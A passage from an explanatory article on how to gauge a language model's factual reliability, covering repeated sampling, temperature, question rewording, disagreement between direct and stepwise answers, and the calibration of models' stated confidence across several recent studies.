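The effect of temperature is easiest to see with single-token answers. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model names Sugeno with probability 0.7, names the other person with probability 0.2, and declines to answer with probability 0.1. These probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at a temperature of 2. Sugeno remains the most common answer and is just as likely to be right, but its frequency ranges from 52% to 91%. Lower temperatures generally make longer answers more consistent too, though their probabilities follow a less simple rule.

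Frequencies measured at different temperatures are therefore not comparable. Some variation remains even at a temperature of 0. *Place Matters* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on legal questions at that temperature. The models' replies to identical questions often varied, so the researchers asked each question ten times and recorded how often the most common reply appeared.

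Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, can also concentrate the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, and the tester can't undo this. Ding suggests this may explain GPT-4.1's confident errors, but did not test it.

Ding's results show that error rates can differ greatly at the same level of agreement. The table covers GPQA answers that a model gave at least 80% of the time. The rows in each pair are based on the same questions.

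| Model and prompt | Share of results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct question | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, direct question | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct question | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |

The larger model repeated its own answers more often than the smaller one, but it was no more accurate. The testers wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, with an average agreement of 0.89 versus 0.82. In a smaller check of three Claude models, the strongest one showed the same kind of overconfidence.

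Step-by-step reasoning reduced confident errors in Ding's data, but it can also make the errors that remain more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, so each model was identical in both conditions. Each answered 1,171 maths and multiple-choice questions eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, were the same:

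$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong replies to the question, and *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of those that give wrong answer *a*. If three of four wrong replies name one person and the fourth names another, *C* is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5.

Turning reasoning on raised *C* in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. For the smaller model on one set of maths problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase was nearly as large when Althoubi counted only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. This suggests that *C* didn't rise mainly because the models got fewer questions wrong when they reasoned, leaving only the questions with one tempting mistake.

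Reasoning raised the share of questions the models mostly got right, which makes high agreement a better sign that an answer is correct, but it also made the remaining mistakes harder to spot by repeating the question. Althoubi's questions did not test factual recall, so the balance between these effects may be different for factual answers.

On SimpleQA, the calibration of answer frequency also differed between model families. With the same questions and grouping method, frequency had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.52 for Mistral Large. A conversion from frequency to accuracy that works for one model would be badly wrong for the other.

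### Answers that change from day to day

Most of these experiments treat the model as fixed, so any variation comes from sampling. But the services people use can also change over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The fact-checkers scored the answers on five criteria, including whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time.

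The test covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics, but some changed from day to day. Several chatbots correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, but on other days said 2022. The women's team won the European Championship in both years. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

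Asking once a day can't show why an answer changed. A model with a constant 70% chance of saying 2025 would give the same answer seven days in a row only about 8% of the time, even if the service hadn't changed. The company might also have updated the model, or the chatbot might have found different web pages. Fact-checking could itself affect later answers, because a chatbot with web access could read the fact-checkers' articles. In a separate analysis, Full Fact listed mistakes it had found in chatbots' answers before it published its own articles.

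To separate these causes, a tester can repeat the question many times on each day. Suppose a chatbot answers 2025 in 17 of 20 attempts one week and in nine of 20 the next. The gap is almost three times its standard error, so the service has probably changed. If the counts are 15 and 13, sampling alone could explain the difference.

Variation within a single session can be just as large. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT judged more than 700 scientific claims true or false, ten times each with identical prompts. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Its overall accuracy was about 80%, but a single answer to one of those evenly split claims was no more likely to be right than wrong.

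### How many attempts are enough?

The compute needed rises in proportion to the number of attempts. Asking all 4,326 SimpleQA questions 100 times each takes 432,600 replies per model. Reasoning models need even more compute because they generate new reasoning tokens for each attempt.

The benefit rises more slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts. The last column of the table gives the highest disagreement rate that is plausible, at 95% confidence, if every reply agrees.

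| Attempts | Standard error if the frequency is 0.70 | Possible disagreement if all replies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calculates how many attempts are needed to estimate a frequency to a chosen precision. It takes 97 attempts to get within 10 percentage points, 385 to get within five, and 9,604 to get within one. These figures are for 95% confidence and assume the hardest case, where the true frequency is 50%.

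Few uses need that much precision. Five or ten attempts are often enough to pick out unreliable answers for checking, because models are very consistent on many questions. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, answered 2,000 questions ten times each. It got 48% of them right every time, 36% wrong every time, and only about 15% right on some attempts and wrong on others. The study counted right answers, not matching ones, so the model may have repeated the same error on some of the questions it always got wrong and given varying wrong answers on others.

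Measuring agreement requires more than one reply. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), the standard estimate of semantic entropy from one reply had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on every test, which is no better than chance. A Bayesian method reached between 0.62 and 0.81 from one reply, but it must have used information other than agreement.

Asking a question more times doesn't make frequency a better guide to accuracy when the model repeats its mistakes. With 50 replies per question, sampling error accounted for very little of the 35-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6's answer frequency and its accuracy. Closing that gap requires graded questions. With 20,000 replies, a tester could ask 1,000 questions 20 times each or 4,000 questions five times each. The second option gives a less precise frequency for each question but four times as many correctness labels.

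In the earlier invented example, 110 of the 200 answers with a frequency of 70% were right, which gives an estimate of 55% with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Only grading more questions would reduce that margin. The tester has to use the same number of attempts when applying the conversion to new questions. A model with a 70% chance of giving an answer has a 17% chance of giving it five times in a row, but less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving it 20 times in a row. Full agreement is therefore much weaker evidence after five attempts than after 20.

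## What does rewording the question add?

Repeating a question shows how consistently a model answers one wording, but users may phrase the question differently. Suppose a tester writes five versions of the Rosenblatt question and asks each one four times. Three versions always produce "Michio Sugeno" and two always produce the same wrong name. Each version looks perfectly reliable on its own, yet "Sugeno" has an answer frequency of only 60% over all 20 replies. A tester who asked only the first version 20 times would have recorded 100%.

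This can happen because a model computes its token probabilities from the whole prompt, so rewording the question can change them. One wording may resemble the text where the model learned the fact, while another may make a better-known prizewinner more likely. At a temperature of 0, if one name has a probability of 51% and another has 49%, the model will give the more probable name nearly every time the tester repeats the question. A slight change of wording can reverse the order of the two names and so change the answer.

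### Turning agreement into a score

The tester can calculate answer frequency as before, using the replies from all the versions together. Suppose there are *W* versions and *n* attempts at each. If the versions are a fair sample of the ways people might ask, the variance of an answer's share is:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Wn}$$

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² measures how much the answer's true frequency differs between versions, and σ<sub>w</sub>² is the average variance of a single attempt within one version. With a budget of 20 attempts, *Wn* is always 20, so more versions reduce only the variance from wording. In the example, σ<sub>b</sub>² is about 0.24 and σ<sub>w</sub>² is zero. The standard error is 0.49 with one version, 0.22 with five and 0.11 with 20.

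More versions of the question are therefore better than more repeats, provided that all the versions ask the same thing. Some repeats still help show why replies differ. In the example, two replies to the same version always match, while replies to two different versions match only 40% of the time, so the differences must come from the wording. If the two rates were equal, rewording would have added nothing to repetition.

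The tester can also check an answer by reversing the question, for example by asking "Which IEEE award did Michio Sugeno receive in 2010?" to see whether the model names the Rosenblatt Award. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against Sugeno, because models often do worse on reversed questions, as Calderon and colleagues found. A matching answer can also mislead, since the model may name that award for any researcher in the field. The tester can check for this by asking the same question about the rival name.

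As with repetition, none of these checks can catch a mistake that the model makes in every version.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

Two versions of a question are equivalent if they have the same correct answers. Small changes in wording can change which answers are correct. "Who received the award in 2010?" and "Who won the 2010 award?" have different answers if the organisers presented the 2010 award a year late. Dropping "IEEE" from the award's name could make the question also refer to another prize with a similar name.

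A tester can have a second model compare the versions of the question, then read a sample of its decisions. Trying the versions on facts the tested model reliably knows also helps. If one version produces errors on those facts, its wording may be the cause.

Breaking a question into steps leaves more room for mistakes. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models to write the steps and checked every set by hand. In a separate test, they inspected 120 sets written by Qwen2.5-72B, and only 103 (86%) kept the meaning and structure of the original question. A service that relied on automatically written steps would therefore flag some right answers because the steps had changed the question.

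### Direct answers and answers in steps

Madhwal and colleagues tested whether a model's direct answer is more likely to be wrong when it disagrees with an answer reached in steps. They used 1,433 closed-book questions from six sets, and every question required combining facts. For example, if the question is when the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened its first location, the steps are to name the chain and then give the date.

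They compared three ways of prompting, which they call regimes:

- **Direct:** the model receives the question and gives a short answer.
- **Assistive:** the model receives all the steps at once, with some worked examples, and writes an answer to each.
- **Incremental:** the model answers each step in a separate request, without seeing the original question. The software inserts earlier answers into later steps.

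The nine models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether two answers had the same meaning, and the method abstained if they didn't. On the coffeehouse question, GPT-5.1 gave 31 March 1971 when answering directly and 30 March, the correct date, when answering in steps. This counted as a disagreement.

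Madhwal and colleagues compared this method with two that need less computation. The first follows the model's direct answer with the question "Are you sure?" The second uses a prompt that allows the model to say "I don't know" and gives 15 examples, including four questions the model had previously got wrong.

They scored each method on how well it caught wrong direct answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flags. F1 combines them:

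$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives F1, then AUROC, for GPT-5.1, using the assistive regime for disagreement. The last column shows the F1 from flagging every answer, calculated from the model's accuracy. Flagging every answer would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Question set | Direct accuracy | "Are you sure?" | "I don't know" allowed | Disagreement | F1 from flagging everything |
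|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 84.6% | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.27 |
| CRAG | 65.0% | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.52 |
| FRAMES | 72.4% | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.43 |
| HotpotQA | 73.7% | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Mintaka | 86.2% | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.24 |
| MuSiQue | 53.9% | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.63 |

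Disagreement between the answers to the two wordings was clearly better than "Are you sure?" on four of the six sets, about equal on Mintaka, and worse on CRAG, where GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer to both wordings. Combining the methods, so that an answer was flagged if either one flagged it, raised the CRAG result to 0.75 and 0.81.

F1 scores overstate how well the method works on weaker models. Qwen3-8B's F1 ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 with the assistive regime, but the model was wrong so often that flagging every answer would have scored 0.86 to 0.94. Disagreement still gave some information about which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. The benefit was clearest for Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.91, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 for asking "Are you sure?".

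For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, accuracy when the direct and assistive answers agree matters more than either measure. On MuSiQue, the published figures imply that GPT-5.1's direct answers were right about 70% of the time when the assistive answer agreed and 25% when it did not.

Madhwal and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 50 times as many right answers on Mintaka questions where its answers agreed as on those where they disagreed. But its answers agreed on 93% of the questions, so the ratio would have been about 14 even if agreement had nothing to do with being right.

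### Is it better than repetition?

Repeating the direct question is the more demanding comparison. Madhwal and colleagues collected seven direct answers per question and used the size of the largest group as the score. Averaged over three question sets, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Seven repeats | Disagreement with assistive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
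| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The disagreement method had a large advantage only for Llama. Repeated sampling had a finer scale, with up to seven levels instead of a yes or no. On average, it used 6.5 times as many tokens as a single direct answer, compared with 5.6 times for the disagreement method and only 1.3 times for "Are you sure?"

The experiment also changed more than the wording. The assistive regime added worked examples and had the model write out intermediate answers, which can help it recall facts. Llama's accuracy on Bamboogle rose from 45.5% to 72.4%, so in many disagreements there, the assistive answer was probably better. A service using Llama could return that answer instead of abstaining.

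This would not help with the strongest models in the study. When GPT-5.1's two answers disagreed, both were wrong 67% of the time. Only the assistive answer was right in 15% of the disagreements, and only the direct answer was right in 18%. Some of these disagreements may also be random variation, since Madhwal and colleagues could not set the model's temperature to 0.

A question like the Rosenblatt one asks for a single fact and has no useful steps, so these results do not show how well agreement across simple rewordings would detect errors on such questions.

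### Confidence should follow the answer

A good confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes and move when the answer's meaning changes. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turned this into three measures:

- **Robustness** is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across equivalent prompts, averaged over questions.
- **Stability** is the same calculation across answers with the same meaning, such as "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno".
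- **Sensitivity** compares the confidence gap between answers with different meanings to the gap between answers with the same meaning.

In symbols, sensitivity is:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|D_i^{\text{different}} - D_i^{\text{same}}\right|$$

where each *D<sub>i</sub>* is the average gap for question *i*. None of the three measures needs an answer key.

A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why the usual measures, ECE and AUROC, are not enough. They gave each simulated question a random difficulty and generated ten answers to it. One estimator gave every answer to a question the same score, which was the exact chance of a right answer to that question. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but its sensitivity was zero. It could be used to identify hard questions, but not to choose between two names offered for the same award.

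They then tested five methods on nine models from the GPT, Mistral, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, using 1,000 questions from each of four sets. The methods were token probability, Platt-scaled token probability, stated confidence, a separately trained classifier, and P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked to judge its own answer. To avoid changing any question's meaning, they reworded only the instructions, for example by replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question".

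P(True) had the highest average AUROC but depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral wrongly named Nicole Scherzinger as the winner of season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, and P(True) for that answer ranged from 0.01 to 0.50 across prompts. Stated confidence was the least robust method on average. The trained classifier and Platt scaling were robust, but their scores changed too little when the answer changed. Stated confidence could have the same fault. Mistral gave several genres for the situation comedy *Amen*, including drama, rock and reggae, and stated a confidence of 0.85 or 0.95 for each.

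High sensitivity alone does not show that a confidence method is good. The formula does not account for the direction of a change in confidence, so a method scores the same for raising its confidence in a wrong answer as for lowering it. Random confidence figures scored higher on sensitivity than three of the five methods.

Xia and colleagues left out methods that measure agreement, partly because of the computation they require. If replies are grouped correctly by meaning, answer frequency is stable by construction, since every reply in a group gets the same score. It also usually differs between answers with different meanings. How robust it is to rewording depends on the prompt, which is the reason to pool answers from several wordings.

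### Easy questions and strict consistency

Rewording can also test whether a model is dependable on tasks it can already do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in 136 families of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter test that required them to get every prompt in a family right on each of four attempts, or 16 right answers out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

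The drop is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would then get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families, which the models get wrong repeatedly, while most families have few or no errors.

We can learn little about factual recall from these figures. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the prompts include an image. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects. The variants can also change the objects or layout, so a model may fail a variant because the task is harder, not because of the wording.

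The prompts are also not typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that at least three of four people answered each starting question correctly, so ambiguity seems to be a smaller concern.

### When the prompt or the grader is at fault

Some apparent sensitivity to wording has nothing to do with what a model knows. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, give the clearest example. They tested small open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each task had 500 examples and five kinds of prompt:

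- a plain instruction
- the instruction placed before the question
- three worked examples
- a changed output format
- no instruction, only a lead-in such as "The answer is:"

In the changed format for the multiple-choice tasks, the model was told to reason step by step and give the letter on the last line, but the scoring program looked for the letter at the start of the reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the average accuracy of five models fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, almost entirely because of this scoring problem. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer", accuracy rose to 75.5%. When they instead had each model finish its reply with a single letter, accuracy was 80.8%.

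The other four prompts also gave very different results. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the ten instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Film-review sentiment | News topics | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.8 | 61.0 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.4 | 37.4 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.6 | 49.4 | 37.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 37.4 | 10.4 |
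| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 91.6 | 75.4 | 56.8 |

Measuring accuracy on a single prompt would have missed all of these gaps. Larger models were not consistently steadier, and a model could be steady on one task but erratic on another. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B barely changed on film reviews but varied by 61 points on news topics.

Some of these gaps probably also come from parsing. A gap of 91.6 points means that DeepSeek-R1's worst accuracy on film reviews was at most 8.4%, although guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. This model normally reasons before it answers, and Karmakar and Chatterjee limited these replies to 32 tokens, so many may have ended before a label appeared. They reworded instructions, not factual questions, so their gaps can't be used to estimate the effect of rewording a question like the Rosenblatt one.

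Parsing is a less likely explanation for the disagreements that Madhwal and colleagues found, because a model compared the meanings of the answers. They also removed 55 of their original 1,488 questions, including ambiguous ones. But ambiguity is easy to miss, and they illustrate their method with an ambiguous question, "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" Going by today's capitals, the answer is Germany if the founders are the six countries that began the European Communities in the 1950s, but Denmark if they are the 12 members when the Union was formed in 1993. A model could use one list when it answers directly and the other when it works in steps.

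Ambiguity can also make disagreement look better at detecting errors than it is. An ambiguous question is more likely to produce conflicting answers, and if the answer key accepts only one reading, an answer to it is also more likely to be marked wrong. Some of the AUROC in these experiments may therefore reflect unclear questions instead of missing knowledge.

To separate these causes, a tester can save the full replies and rescore them with a different parser to see which changes came from the grading. For the remaining disagreements, the tester can state the intended meaning in the question, for example by adding "counting the 12 members in 1993", and ask every version again. If the answers now agree, the original question was probably unclear, and a service should ask its user which meaning they intend.

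## How far can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

Asking a model how sure it is can take only one reply, while repeating or rewording the question takes many. The stated confidence is often too high, especially on hard questions, but on some recent models it separates right answers from wrong ones well.

### Ways to ask

The simplest method asks for the answer and its probability together. For the Rosenblatt question, the prompt might be:

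`Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? Give only the name and the chance that it is correct, from 0 to 100. Format: {"answer": "...", "probability": ...}`

The table compares this with four other methods. The replies are invented.

| Method | What the tester asks for | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and probability together | A name and the chance that it is right | Michio Sugeno, 85 |
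| Probability in a second turn | After the answer, the chance that it is right | 75 |
| Several guesses | The three best guesses, each with a probability | Sugeno 60, one rival 25, another 5 |
| Verbal categories | A choice from "very low" to "very high" | High |
| True-or-false check | Whether "Michio Sugeno" is the right answer | True |

Asking for the model's confidence in a second turn takes an extra request, but it doesn't affect the answer, which the model has already given. When the tester asks for both at once, the request for a confidence figure might change the answer. Asking for several guesses makes the model consider alternative answers before it gives a figure.

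Measuring the calibration of confidence stated in words requires converting the words into numbers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used seven categories spaced evenly from 0 to 1, which makes "high" 0.83. A model's "high" may not correspond to 83% confidence, so the ECE depends partly on the conversion, while the AUROC depends only on the order of the categories.

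A true-or-false check gives a single "True" or "False". Researchers with access to token probabilities usually use P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True", as the score. A tester with only the text can repeat the check and count how often the model replies "True", or ask the model for a numerical confidence instead.

### Two early findings

Two studies from 2023 seem to conflict. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that, for models trained on human feedback, confidence written in text was better calibrated than token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was much too high. Across eight question sets, mostly reasoning tasks such as maths problems, most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%. GPT-3 had an average ECE of 0.520 and an AUROC of 0.513, barely better than chance. GPT-4 did better, with an ECE of 0.180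 and an AUROC of 0.627.

Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues found overconfidence by comparing it with the share of right answers. Both findings can be true because stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be poorly calibrated.

The prompts also differed. Tian and colleagues introduced the prompt that asks for several guesses, whereas Xiong and colleagues' main overconfidence figures come from a plain request for one answer and its confidence. When Xiong and colleagues tried the several-guesses prompt on GPT-3.5, they got an average ECE of 0.178 and AUROC of 0.652, compared with 0.250 and 0.564 for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one confidence figure.

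A low ECE in these tests could also mislead. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of one set of maths problems right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence didn't help identify the wrong answers.

### Recent results on multiple-choice questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions split equally among physical scenarios, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times, giving a letter and a probability.

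The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy, *a*, as its confidence for every answer. This score is *a*(1 − *a*).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
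| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini's is partly due to being right more often. Claude's confidence improves on the constant figure by 0.079, and Gemini's by 0.040. Claude's smoothed ECE is also better, at 0.059 compared with 0.115 for Gemini. The gap in ordinary ECE is much smaller, and no larger than the typical variation between Gemini's three runs.

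The reliability of stated confidence can vary more within a model family than between families. Of the 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro ties for the best Brier score and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the worst, so a tester learns little from knowing only that a model is a Gemini.

The mix of questions probably makes the best models look better than they would on ordinary factual questions. A model can earn a good Brier score by giving high confidence to the calculations, which were easy for nearly all the models, and low confidence to the unknowable questions. This requires the model to recognise the type of question, which is easier than telling which of two similar names it remembers correctly. The prompt also defined 25 as a random guess among four options. Models often gave that figure for the unknowable questions, although they guessed right more than a quarter of the time.

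Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 older models on six question sets. Most questions were multiple choice or true-or-false, and no set asked for short answers to open trivia questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That nine-point gap depends heavily on the choice of questions. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, where their average accuracy was 58.6%, but most were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

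Michael and colleagues isolated this effect with a question set called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached, and the model must guess their age at death and state the chance that the guess is within a given number of years. US life tables give the true chance, so the researchers could vary the difficulty by changing only the margin. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

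On LifeEval, reasoning models' stated confidence matched the true chance much more closely than other models' did, with an average correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score also improved with more reasoning, from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, though high effort brought no further gain, at 0.121. A test that forbids reasoning may therefore get worse confidence figures as well as worse answers.

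### Recent results on short answers

The most encouraging result for short answers comes from a small test. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and removed one whose answer was disputed. When the models gave an answer and a confidence together, the results were:

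| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 90.9% | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 0.048 | 0.937 |

DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude only eight, so one unusual error could change either AUROC noticeably. The grading may also slightly overstate the models' accuracy. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that text matching had marked wrong, and relabelled four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's as right. They did not do the same for answers marked right, so any wrong answers that text matching had accepted would still count as right.

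Stated confidence is much less well calibrated on SimpleQA. The lowest ECE in the test by Wang, Xiao and colleagues was 0.203, for Claude Opus 4.6, about three times that model's ECE on ConfidenceBench. SimpleQA's questions are difficult by design, which may explain part of the gap.

Difficulty alone may not produce such large errors. In August 2026, for an updated version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), Kale asked four models 783 factual questions without web search. GPT-5 mini answered 52.3% correctly, with an ECE of 0.10, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 41.4% correctly, with an ECE of 0.14. Their Brier scores were 0.11 and 0.17. If each model had given its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, the scores would have been about 0.25 and 0.24.

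Kale also reports low ECEs for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the accuracy figures for those models are inconsistent. Kale gives GPT-5's overall accuracy without search as 75.5%, but a breakdown of 655 of the 783 questions shows only 237 right answers without search. Even if GPT-5 got the other 128 questions right, its overall accuracy would be only about 47%. The figures for the two smaller models do not have this problem, but the inconsistency is a reason to treat them with some caution too.

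Models also make some errors without any sign of doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, published in October 2026, tracked the wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave to TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions. With answer-only instructions, 36% of the errors persisted through about ten rewordings of the question without the model ever expressing doubt. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" reduced that share to 4%, mostly because the models then expressed doubt at least once.

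The remaining 4% were hard to detect. Seven methods based on uncertainty missed about half of them on average. Methods that used uncertainty expressed in words were best at finding errors where the model had admitted doubt and worst at finding errors it had stated firmly. Only two methods did this, and one also used the model's internal state, so the result is weak evidence about numerical confidence. It does suggest that testers should let a model express doubt before concluding that it has none.

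### Why the figures are wrong

A chat model tends to state higher confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed this by putting the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asking the model for its confidence as a percentage. The table shows how much higher the percentage was in the first case.

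| Models and questions | Difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Six open-weight models, multiple choice | 18.1 points |
| Six open-weight models, the same subjects without options | 16.5 points |
| Six open-weight models, maths problems | 10.1 points |
| Six open-weight models, common misconceptions | 8.0 points |
| GPT-5.2, multiple choice | 11.2 points |

The multiple-choice average hides large differences between the open-weight models. The gap was 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B and only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

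Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. In the test without answer options, this lowered the average expected calibration error by 0.148. Xiong and colleagues tried a similar prompt in 2023, asking about each answer in a new conversation. Of the prompts they tested, this one helped GPT-4 most consistently.

The benefit may be smaller in normal use than the multiple-choice results suggest. In those tests, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three-quarters of these answers were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them. Almost anything that lowers confidence will improve ECE on such a set. For a model already underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on ConfidenceBench, moving the answer could make calibration worse.

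Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people talk about confidence, and people seldom say they are 35% sure. Later training seems to make stated confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions and found that the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages was higher for the chat version in all six cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 0.17 to 0.41. One possible cause is that the training rewards confident replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that reward models, which score replies during training, often gave higher scores to confident replies whether or not they were right.

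On LifeEval, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models. Rounding 83% to 85% does little harm to calibration, but it leaves more answers with the same confidence, which makes them harder to rank.

Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed only how they asked two models for their confidence. One version used different words, and another asked for the chance that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. Stated confidence changed by four to eight percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed 80%, so a service that showed only answers above that threshold would have shown or hidden them depending on the wording. Neither new wording was better for both models.

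### Comparing an answer with invented rivals

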